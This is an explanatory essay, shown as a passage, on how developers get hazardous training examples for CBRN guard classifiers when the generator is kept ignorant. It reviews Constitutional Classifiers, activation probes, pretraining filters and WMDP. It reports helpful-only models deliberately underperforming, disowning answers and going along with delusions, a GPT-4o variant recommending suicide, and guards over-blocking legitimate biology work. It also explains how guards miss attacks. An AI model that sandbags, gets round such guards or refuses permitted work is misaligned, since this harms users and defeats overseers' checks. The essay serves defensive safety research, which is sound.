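# Where guard classifiers get their dangerous training examples when the model they protect has been kept ignorant

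## Why a guard needs dangerous examples that a filtered model cannot write

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Some of that text covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and developers worry that a chatbot could pass the knowledge on to someone who means harm. They can keep the dangerous text out of pretraining, and they can add a classifier, a second model that flags dangerous exchanges so that the developer can block them. If they do both, the chatbot lacks the knowledge to write the dangerous examples that the classifier has to learn from.

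The generator is the deployed model that answers users, and the guard is a separate classifier. An input guard reads only the user's request, an output guard reads only the generator's answer, and a whole-exchange guard reads both together. The difference matters because a request to "go on with step four" gives an input guard almost no information.

Hazard filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, and a filtered generator is a model trained on what remains. Frontier developers increasingly filter their data this way, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Filtered models vary in how ignorant they are. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed CBRN text and cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, so much of the ability survived. In *Deep Ignorance*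 (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on text without dual-use biology, and these models did no better than guessing on one form of their test.

That test came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a common benchmark in this field. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published it as 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote questions about topics close to hazardous knowledge, such as a precursor or one component of a dangerous technique, without including the hazardous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues removed questions their reviewers flagged as sensitive, but kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after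 a procedure meant to erase the hazardous knowledge, which is some evidence that the public questions can stand in for the sensitive ones. The benchmark also comes with 24,453 related biology documents, which researchers must apply to access.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four openly released models WMDP scores between 78% and 86% on biology and between 65% and 77% on chemistry, where random guessing would score 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology set. Li and colleagues point out that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts it has. A low score is more informative, because a model without the facts probably cannot help much.

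### Why use both

A filtered generator can still use dangerous material supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A generator with a search tool could find such a passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore argue for a second layer of defence. The one they tested changes the model's internal processing, but their argument also applies to a guard. Whether a text is harmful also depends on context, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A guard's input includes the user's question, whereas a filter has to classify a document long before anyone asks about it.

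Determined attackers find ways past guards, and a guard protects only where somebody runs it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a lapse at a company that does use guards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without a guard, whereas the effects of filtering come with the weights, though they may not last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, restored the performance lost to filtering for about $80 of computing, in models that read protein sequences instead of prose. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a harmless stand-in and actively suppressed the subject during pretraining. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text to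 match an unfiltered model as a model with filtering alone needed.

The two defences may also help each other. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) expect that an advanced model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give a guard more text to inspect.

### Three jobs that need knowledge

Suppose the developer has only the filtered generator to produce hazardous examples, meaning dangerous requests, answers or documents labeled as hazardous for training or testing a guard. Someone has to write the requests, write correct answers to them, and judge whether the answers are correct. These three tasks require quite different amounts of knowledge.

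Of the examples a guard needs, requests take the least knowledge to write. A person who has never baked can ask how to get a sourdough loaf to rise, and a filtered generator that has seen the name of a subject can probably write a request for instructions in it. This is an inference that Rathi and Radford, whose study is the closest evidence, did not test. An experienced baker, however, asks about one stage of the process in technical terms and may never mention bread. A generator that lacks knowledge of the subject will tend to write novice requests and miss expert ones like this.

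Writing a correct answer requires knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never baked can write something that looks like a recipe, with ingredients and numbered steps, but the quantities and times will be guesses. A reader who doesn't bake either couldn't tell from the format that they are guesses.

Judging an answer, like marking an exam, is usually done with an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for language models that grade, in which the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct with respect to the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that, without a reference, such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. The reference answer to a hazardous question is itself hazardous,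 so supplying one means that someone else must hold the dangerous material. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP is an easier version of the same task, because the model only has to pick the right answer from four. A filtered generator that can only guess on such a test is unlikely to do better at judging a page of free text.

The model's ignorance is therefore less of a problem for an input guard than for the other types. An input guard can learn to some extent from requests alone, but an output guard needs answers, and a whole-exchange guard needs requests paired with their answers.

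### What a filtered model can still do

Rathi and Radford give the most detailed picture of the abilities that remain after filtering. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they filtered out medicine instead and tried to leave biology intact. They trained a series of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web text and compared several ways of filtering it. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier marks as medical. Token filtering targets individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, and has two variants. With loss masking, the model sees the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model does not see them either.

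Removal had by far the strongest effect. An unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computing to match the largest removal model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

The filtered models' written answers bear most directly on the guard's problem. Rathi and Radford asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the replies. According to the body of the paper, token filtering made replies about ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be coherent and relevant; a figure caption gives up to twenty times and three times. In both cases, correctness fell much more than coherence and relevance. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid,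 the document-filtered model gave a well-organized list of signs and said that a cold occurs below 40°F. A loss-masking model described a blood clot in an artery as an infection, then recommended treatment in the usual tone of a health website. These models are small, and a larger filtered model would presumably write wrong answers more fluently.

Yet the same filtered models could recognize medical text. Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probe did only marginally worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered baseline, and the gap closed as the models grew.

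They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests, and tested them on fresh questions of both kinds. The removal model refused health questions twice as often as the baseline, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The loss-masking model refused slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, though it separated them better when it was trained to respond with a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

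This is surprising because earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic language were worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford attribute the different results to a difference between the tasks. A model filtered for toxicity has still been trained on offensive words in other contexts and has to identify how a text uses them, whereas a model filtered for medicine may only have to detect that the words are unfamiliar.

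If that is right, the ability should fail inside the removed subject, where everything is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by using probes to separate neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. Token-filtered models were substantially worse at this than both the baseline and the document-filtered models. The test covered only 61-million-parameter models and two branches of medicine, so the evidence is thin, but it bears on the distinction a guard has to draw. A useful guard separates hazardous texts from near-miss examples, which are harmless texts that closely resemble them in topic and wording. A guard that blocks every question about chemistry is easy to build but of little use. A filtered generator could perhaps flag a whole subject, but it is a poor candidate for labelling texts within it.

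### An invented example

In this invented example, which uses made-up numbers, the dangerous knowledge is how to make a fictional compound called Tessavane. A developer asks a filtered generator for 1,000 answers that explain this, labels them all hazardous, and trains an output guard on them together with 1,000 harmless texts about everyday chemistry. Most of the "dangerous" answers are vague or wrong. They repeat the compound's name and mention lethal quantities and secret stages, but give no detail that would work. The guard cannot detect that the chemistry is flawed, and it learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, which is a handful of words and a tone.

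The developer tests the guard on 100 more answers from the same generator, and the guard flags 97. Then a chemist who knows how to make tessavane writes 100 correct answers. The guard flags the 60 that contain the telltale words and passes the other 40, which read like a laboratory notebook and refer to the compound by a catalogue number. Its recall on the chemist's answers, meaning the share of truly hazardous texts it flags, is therefore 60%.

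The fall from 97 to 60 comes from distribution shift, a difference between the texts used to train or test a classifier and those it receives in use. The developer's own test could not reveal the shift because the test answers came from the same source as the training answers. Ten thousand more answers from that generator would not help if none resembled the 40 that got through.

Suppose the guard also checks 900 harmless texts, 90 of which contain the telltale words, including a thriller, some news reports and a safety leaflet. It flags all 90, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The guard has now flagged 150 texts, 60 of them hazardous, so its precision, the share of flagged texts that are hazardous, is 40%. Unlike the other two measures, precision depends heavily on how rare the hazardous texts are. With the same 100 hazardous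 answers among 99,900 harmless texts, a 10% false-positive rate means 9,990 false alarms, and precision drops to about 0.6%. The developer could lower the false-positive rate by training on near-miss examples such as the safety leaflet, but this would not help the guard catch the 40 hazardous answers it missed.

A guard built on an unfiltered language model could perhaps use its own knowledge of chemistry to do better than its examples, but the developer would then be keeping an unfiltered model after all, and the labels would still train the guard to treat wrong answers as hazardous. Rathi and Radford offer some indirect evidence on whether a classifier can do better than the labels it was trained on. They trained larger classifiers on labels from a weak one. Those that judged single tokens outperformed the weak classifier, while those that judged whole documents, which is closer to a guard's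 usual task, did consistently worse. The texts in that experiment were genuine, and only the labels were poor.

### Where the examples can come from

So the developer has to look beyond the filtered generator. It can keep an unfiltered model in-house, such as a helpful-only model, which it has trained to assist with any request, or borrow an open model from somebody else if it has no suitable one. It can also use published scientific papers, texts that experts have labeled by hand, or indicators of dangerous content that a government agency supplies without the secrets behind them. A guard can also learn from the attempts of red teamers, who deliberately try to get forbidden content out of a system in order to test it, and from those of users caught in real misuse. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA face a similar problem and can draw on protein design tools. Every one of these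 arrangements has a custodian, whoever stores and controls the dangerous examples or the model able to write them. Each therefore raises the questions of who holds the dangerous material and what the guard can recognize after training.

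## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: an unfiltered internal model writes the examples

The most direct way to get dangerous examples is to keep a model that can write them, as Anthropic did for the guards on its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A helpful-only model turned the list into requests and answers, which they used to train an input guard and an output guard. They were not trying to protect a model that had been kept ignorant, but they describe how to make hazardous examples in bulk in enough detail that we can ask which steps a filtered model could have done.

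Anthropic built two systems. The first, a prototype covering CBRN weapons in general, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The second covered only chemical weapons and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In an automated test using kinds of attack absent from the training data, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without guards. Most of the experiments below concern the second system.

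### From a list of rules to a trained guard

The constitution for chemical weapons has a harmful part and a harmless part. The harmful part names activities, such as acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, without explaining how to do them. The harmless part is much longer and covers innocent chemistry such as soap and batteries, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everyday requests. A few of its entries, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Accessing a college laboratory", look strange on their own, but they use words from the harmful list in innocent contexts, presumably to stop the guard from relying on telltale words, as the Tessavane guard did.

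Choosing the categories requires knowledge of the subject, and Sharma and colleagues credit three people with expertise on the areas of harm. The finished list contains no recipes, so they could publish it. A filtered model would be a poor choice to draft the list, since a missing category leaves a gap in every later step. This limitation hardly matters, because a few human experts can write a list this short.

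The helpful-only model then writes requests that cover all the categories. A filtered model could do part of this job, since the constitution would supply topics it might not think of itself, but it would still tend to write like someone who doesn't know the subject.

Next, the same helpful-only model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests. This step needs the most hazardous knowledge. A filtered model would fill the harmful examples with confident errors, like the replies Rathi and Radford got from their models trained without medical text. The published pipeline has no step that would catch these errors. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security, so they may have checked the answers for accuracy, but they don't report how many were correct.

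Sharma and colleagues do describe a check for refusals. A language model reads the requests and answers and removes any in which the helpful-only model declined to help. A filtered model could do this well, because refusals look much the same whatever the subject. If refusals were left in and labelled as hazardous, the guard would learn to flag them. Sharma and colleagues call removing refusals and off-topic replies crucial, although they say they did not test all of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

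To add variety, Sharma and colleagues then translated and paraphrased the texts, changed the system prompts, and applied disguises from known attacks. This work mostly requires skill with language, but some of it requires knowledge of the subject. A model that has never seen a technical term may mistranslate it or replace it with a more familiar one, and the text would still be labelled hazardous even though the hazardous content was gone. To catch such changes in their test set, they gave both the original and the disguised request to a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and discarded the disguised request if the two answers had too little in common. A filtered model could not be used for this check, because it would not produce proper answers to compare.

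The training itself has one difficulty that comes up again later. An output guard has to stop a bad answer while the generator is still writing it, but each training label applies to a complete answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the guard to predict, after every token, whether the whole answer would turn out harmful. They could use the guard's score at the current token, s_t, or its highest score so far. The highest score matches actual use better, because a system cannot take back the decision to stop, but it makes training unstable. So they blended the two:

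p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, the output guard stopped the answer only after harmful content had appeared.

Grading those tests also required the helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues had it answer each forbidden question and collected the points its answers had in common into a marking scheme. A language model then compared the guarded system's answers with the scheme. A developer with only filtered models lacks such an answer key. The training examples and the marking scheme both come from the helpful-only model, however. If it lacks knowledge of a dangerous method, the guard may never be trained on an example of that method, and an attacker who obtains it will get no credit under the scheme. Outside attackers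 add variety to the requests but do not remove this gap.

### When the writer of the examples is flawed

This method assumes that a helpful-only model will comply with harmful requests. Researchers who examined five such models in 2026 found that one of them, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused these requests, and that a version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. The pipeline's filter should catch the refusals, but it can't supply the missing examples. If the model refuses the most serious requests most often, which seems likely, the training data will have the fewest examples of the kind the guard needs most.

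A filter that looks only for refusals would miss other flaws. Most of the models went along with users' delusions, so they might accept a request's false premise and give an answer that is useless as chemistry. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when a standing instruction told them to refuse. A developer who asks such a model for one harmful and one harmless answer to the same request could end up with two harmful ones, one of them mislabelled. Two models disowned their harmful answers when the user asked about them afterwards. If training examples with several turns include these apologies, a guard might learn to detect the apologies instead of the dangerous content.

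The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 also deliberately underperformed on an arithmetic test much more often than the ordinary version did. The researchers had given it a goal that a good score would endanger, so the behavior may not carry over to writing examples. If it did, it would be hard to detect, because deliberately poor examples look like those from a model that lacks the knowledge to write better ones.

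OpenAI has had similar problems. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, used for internal evaluations, that recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Further training on harmless human-written data made the behavior worse.

The researchers who ran the 2026 tests also trained their own models simply to comply with harmful requests, and these models showed many of the same faults. Adding training on a written description of the intended character reduced most of the faults, but the models still often went along with delusions, and one version of the method made deliberate underperformance more common. The researchers did not train guards on any of these models' output, so the effects on a guard described here are inferences.

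### Changing one ingredient at a time

Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations, which are tests that change one ingredient at a time. They measured the share of attacks that a guard caught at a fixed false-positive rate. More training data helped substantially, and so did larger guards, in a comparison of five model sizes. More kinds of rewording generally helped too, although they tested this with only a quarter of the training data. These results concern attacks on the subjects that the constitution lists, so they are not evidence that more synthetic text would teach a guard to recognize a hazard that the list omits.

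Sharma and colleagues found that adding harmless examples generated from the constitution improved robustness by over 40%, compared with guards whose only harmless examples came from a fixed pool of ordinary text. A guard flags any text that scores above a threshold. If it gives a high score to harmless text about natural gas purification, the threshold must be high to avoid false alarms, which lets more attacks through. Training on such near-miss examples lowers the scores of harmless text, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks. Removing any one of the three groups in the harmless list hurt performance, especially for the output guard, so harmless chemistry examples alone are not enough.

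A developer with a filtered generator can still produce much of this material, such as text about soap, phishing or natural gas, because it requires no hazardous knowledge. The generator would have more trouble with legitimate advanced chemistry close to the boundary, because hazard filtering may have removed some of it along with the dangerous text.

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming, in which a helpful-only model invents new attacks, and found that the resulting data helped. They left such data out of the chemical weapons system because the supposedly benign requests resembled the harmful categories so closely that the labels became unreliable.

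In another ablation, Sharma and colleagues built the guard from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the base model, which had only been pretrained; one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, which includes refusing; and one with further training to be helpful only. The base model made the best guard for both requests and answers. They suspect that the other two carried over ideas of harm that conflicted with the constitution. For instance, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has to unlearn this before it can flag chemical weapons alone.

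So the guard need not be the same kind of model as the one that writes the examples. The writer has to produce dangerous text on request, but the guard only has to classify it, and training for compliance made the guard worse at that. All three starting points shared the same pretraining, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guard built from a hazard-filtered base model would do as well.

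### Hard chemistry and the limits of examples

There is some reason to think it would not. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical weapons guards on harmless exam questions from two public tests. The guards wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The rate for real conversations about chemistry was much closer to the MMLU rate, with the guards blocking 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the generator refused by itself.

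Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on the hard questions to the guard's limited understanding of technical content. In support, they found that larger guards generally had lower false-positive rates on both tests when they caught the same share of attacks. This trend suggests that the guard needs knowledge that examples cannot easily teach. An example can show that one particular reaction is harmless, but to classify a reaction it has never seen, the guard needs to know roughly what the reaction produces and what people use the product for. There are far too many reactions to cover by example, so most of this knowledge has to come from pretraining.

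If that is right, building the guard from a filtered base model would weaken the guard as well as the generator. This is an inference, but it fits Rathi and Radford's finding that small models with medical content filtered out of their training data had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. Building the guard from an unfiltered base model would be safer, but the developer would have to keep such a model.

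Knowledge alone is not enough to make a model a good guard, either. Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guard, with written instructions but no special training. Although Sonnet is more capable than Haiku, it was less robust than the trained Haiku guards. Adding examples to the instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Some false alarms come from the rules themselves, and a larger guard would not remove them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Flagged users got an answer from a less capable model, which by August 2026 was Opus 5, instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reduced these false alarms. Staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses, using comments from experts inside and outside the company,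 then developed new training data from it and retrained the guard. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The guard still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic used the same pipeline as in 2025, in which a model writes examples from rules and the guard is trained on them, but it does not name the model that wrote the new examples. It says it checked that the new guard still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no recall figure. The 85% alone therefore doesn't show how much the guard improved and how much Anthropic narrowed what it is supposed to catch.

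### The 2026 successor

An output guard that never sees the request can miss a harmful answer whose meaning depends on that request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output guards with one that reads the whole exchange as the generator writes. The existing input guard, trained on the same sort of synthetic data as before, worked for this once it could read the answer too. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as in the old system, although this rests on only two weaknesses in the new system and thirteen in the old.

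The new guard cost about 50% more to run. To reduce this cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller guard in front of it, which checks all traffic and passes on about 10%. A flag from the smaller guard triggers a second check instead of a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable. Together with newer models and other technical improvements, this arrangement cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

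Cunningham and colleagues then tried a first stage that needs much less computation, an activation probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a hazard score. It needs very little computation because the generator has already produced the activations. For a generator with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

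The probe faces the same difficulty as the earlier output guard, since the labels cover whole exchanges. An answer that turns dangerous in its third paragraph has an innocent opening, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for treating that opening as innocent. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger the probe. They also weighted the error at each token t by

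w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, τ controls how sharply the weights vary, and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the innocent opening costs the probe nothing. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a great deal of weight, which is what a developer wants, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

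The probe was trained on about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges, and training on more did not improve it. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the separate guard agreed less often than two separate guards did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

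The final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard. For those exchanges, the probe's score counts for 55% of the final score and the guard's for 45%. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It used roughly a fortieth of the compute that the single whole-exchange guard needs.

Probes may also suit a developer who has few dangerous examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions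 with Activation Probes*, trained probes entirely on synthetic text and tested them on varied real data. Given one high-stakes text and one ordinary text, their probes scored the high-stakes one higher more than 91% of the time on average. Neither study covered a subject that developers had removed from the training data of the model that wrote the synthetic examples.

### The generators behind these guards are not ignorant

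Anthropic's documents suggest that the models its guards protect contain a good deal of knowledge about dangerous subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and described Fable 5 as the form with extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, describes the same arrangement. Because the two forms share one model, any dangerous knowledge in one is also in the other. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic justified the guards by citing the research-level biology skills of models in this class.

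On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats even its small, fast model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic removes any CBRN text from the pretraining data of its deployed models. The Transparency Hub mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification" but does not specify what the classification removes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions removing illegal content but does not mention weapons. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic leaves weapons text in, because the form has a heading for illegal content and none for text that is legal but hazardous. The hazard filtering that Anthropic described in 2025 was research on models it had pretrained from scratch for the purpose. If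 Anthropic does filter the data for its deployed models, they still know enough that it wants guards.

A developer can switch a guard off for particular people, which is one practical reason to prefer it to filtering the pretraining data. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic allowed some users access to models whose output the guards do not restrict. A filtered generator would be no use to a vaccine researcher with such an exemption, because the model would lack the knowledge. Sharma and colleagues also objected that pretraining filters are less flexible than guards.

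### Would the method work on an ignorant generator?

Cunningham and colleagues did not test a probe on a hazard-filtered generator, so its performance there can only be inferred. A probe can use only the information in the generator's activations. If Rathi and Radford's results for medicine carry over, a probe on a filtered generator would probably detect that a conversation had moved into chemistry, but would be less reliable at telling a weapon from a pesticide.

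In the 2026 system this would also limit the separate guard, which reads only the exchanges the probe passes on. If the probe misses a hazardous exchange, even a well-informed guard can't catch it. The developer could set the probe to pass on everything in the general subject area, which would be expensive for a chemistry service but perhaps acceptable elsewhere. The developer could also return to using a small separate guard as the first stage, but that earlier arrangement cost about eight times as much as the final system.

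The probe may work better when the prompt contains a hazardous document, which is also when a filtered generator is most dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about a passage in the prompt. To do so, a model has to represent some of the passage's content internally, and a probe might be able to detect that. The probe would need training examples in which the generator works from such documents, since the activations may look different without them.

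A guard that reads only text has a related problem, because its examples come from a knowledgeable model and the filtered generator writes differently. The difference is probably tolerable when the generator answers from memory, because its answer will be fluent but wrong, and an attacker gains little if the guard lets it through (though bad chemistry can still injure whoever tries it). Poor answers may also be easier to catch. Sharma and colleagues found that their output guards did better on answers to unfamiliar attacks than on answers to familiar ones. They suggest this is partly because the unfamiliar attacks tended to degrade the generator's answers, making them look more suspicious. But the generator in that test knew the subject, and its garbled answers may not resemble those of a model that never learned it.

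An answer based on a document is more worrying. It may be correct wherever the document is correct, borrow its wording and omit what it omits. A helpful-only model writing from memory is more likely to produce a complete set of instructions in the style of a chatbot. A guard trained only on answers written from memory could miss those based on documents, although a guard that reads the whole exchange would have a better chance of catching them if it also read the document. The developer could fill this gap by giving hazardous documents to the filtered generator and training the guard on its answers. The filtered model could then write the dangerous examples, the step it is otherwise least suited to, but someone would have to hold the documents.

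A filtered generator also makes the finished guard harder to test. Sharma and colleagues score an attack by how much of a helpful-only model's answer it extracts. Attacks on a filtered generator would score low even if the guard let everything through, so a bad guard could look effective. Cunningham and colleagues could compare guards that protected different Claude models because they judged that the choice of model had little effect on the result, but with a filtered generator the effect could be large. The developer would have to test the guard in front of an unfiltered model, or run it directly on dangerous answers from another source.

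## Two filters for pretraining text: synthetic answers and scientific papers as examples

Hazard filtering depends on a classifier that reads hundreds of millions of documents before pretraining starts and picks out the dangerous ones. A developer that wants an ignorant generator therefore needs labelled examples of hazardous text long before it builds a guard, and it can't get them from the filtered generator, which does not exist yet. Once the filter has run, the developer could train a guard on the removed documents instead of deleting them.

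Two groups have published enough about their filters to show where the examples came from. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their classifiers on answers written by a language model. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford relied mostly on scientific papers.

### Anthropic's filter and its synthetic test

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had models write some. They labelled as harmful the answers that a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to WMDP questions. They labelled as harmless the answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

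The classifiers differed widely in how much compute they needed. The one that needed the least measures how densely names from a list of dangerous entities occur in each document. FastText, a standard tool for classifying text, learns from single words and pairs of neighbouring words and ignores the rest of the word order. Two others apply a constitution for CBRN content. One is a small language model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples, following the method Sharma and colleagues used for their guards. The other is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is given the constitution as an instruction and has no special training.

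The remaining method uses a "canary" model, which specializes in harmful text. A language model's perplexity on a document measures how much the document surprises it:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

N is the number of tokens in document d, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the canary's training text. For example, if the forbidden subject were beekeeping, a canary trained on many beekeeping manuals would predict a page on hive inspections better than an ordinary model would. Both models would predict a phrase like "on the other hand" well and a random serial number poorly, so neither string would affect the comparison much.

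Chen and colleagues built canaries either by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents or by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a helpful-only model. Both methods require existing harmful documents. Fine-tuning also produces a model fluent in the text that the developer wants to keep away from its generator.

A developer that has pretrained both a filtered generator and an unfiltered twin, as Chen and colleagues did, already has a similar pair. Text that the unfiltered twin predicts much better than the filtered model does probably belongs to the removed subject, so the difference in prediction could serve as a crude guard. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and it would probably flag the whole subject, not only the dangerous part.

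They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Sonnet with the constitution had the highest F1, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second at 0.94. Chen and colleagues left the list of names out of this comparison because the list covers only some kinds of harm.

The test was probably easy. Every text was a direct answer to an exam question, and the harmful and harmless answers came from different exams. An answer about photosynthesis is very different from one about a weapons agent, so a classifier could do well without being tested on texts that are borderline between harmful and harmless.

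### When the best classifier made the filter worse

Running Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the small fine-tuned model scanned it instead. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the filter: the small model alone, the small model with the list of names, and a two-step version that added Sonnet. They pretrained models from scratch on the filtered data and tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

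Adding the list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that contained the names. Adding Sonnet eliminated the benefit, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic answers in the test (distribution shift). Harm may also be too subtle to define in an instruction, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to recognize it from labelled examples.

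The experiment's design supports the distribution-shift explanation and narrows it down. WMDP supplied the questions for both the synthetic test and the final exam, so the hazardous topics matched. The main difference was in form, since the test consisted of chatbot-style answers and the corpus consisted of web pages, papers and other online text. An output guard reads chatbot-style answers, so the test would suit a guard better than it suited a filter, although it includes no attackers' disguises.

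Other things may have contributed. The experiment never tested Sonnet, the winning classifier, as a filter by itself. If Sonnet reviewed documents that the small model had flagged, as "two-step" suggests, it could only put documents back, and each hazardous document it wrongly cleared returned to the training data. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, whereas a filter depends mainly on recall. A classifier that flags too few texts as harmful could therefore have the best F1 score and still make a poor filter. A poor filter would explain a smaller drop in hazardous knowledge but not a rise, though the rise was slight and may be noise.

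Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged documents and found that the samples matched the content they meant to remove, which suggests good precision. To learn about recall, they would have had to look for hazardous text among the documents the filter passed, which is much harder because such text is rare.

They chose the small fine-tuned model alone as their filter. At the threshold they highlight, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop is only 2.9 percentage points, but guessing alone scores 25%, so the unfiltered model had only 8.7 points of knowledge to lose, and it lost a third of them:

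(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both scores have an error of ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the cut is 33%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Since the unfiltered model scored not far above chance, the experiment is weak evidence about how the filter would perform for a model that would otherwise score far above chance.

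### Deep Ignorance: papers, rewrites and web pages

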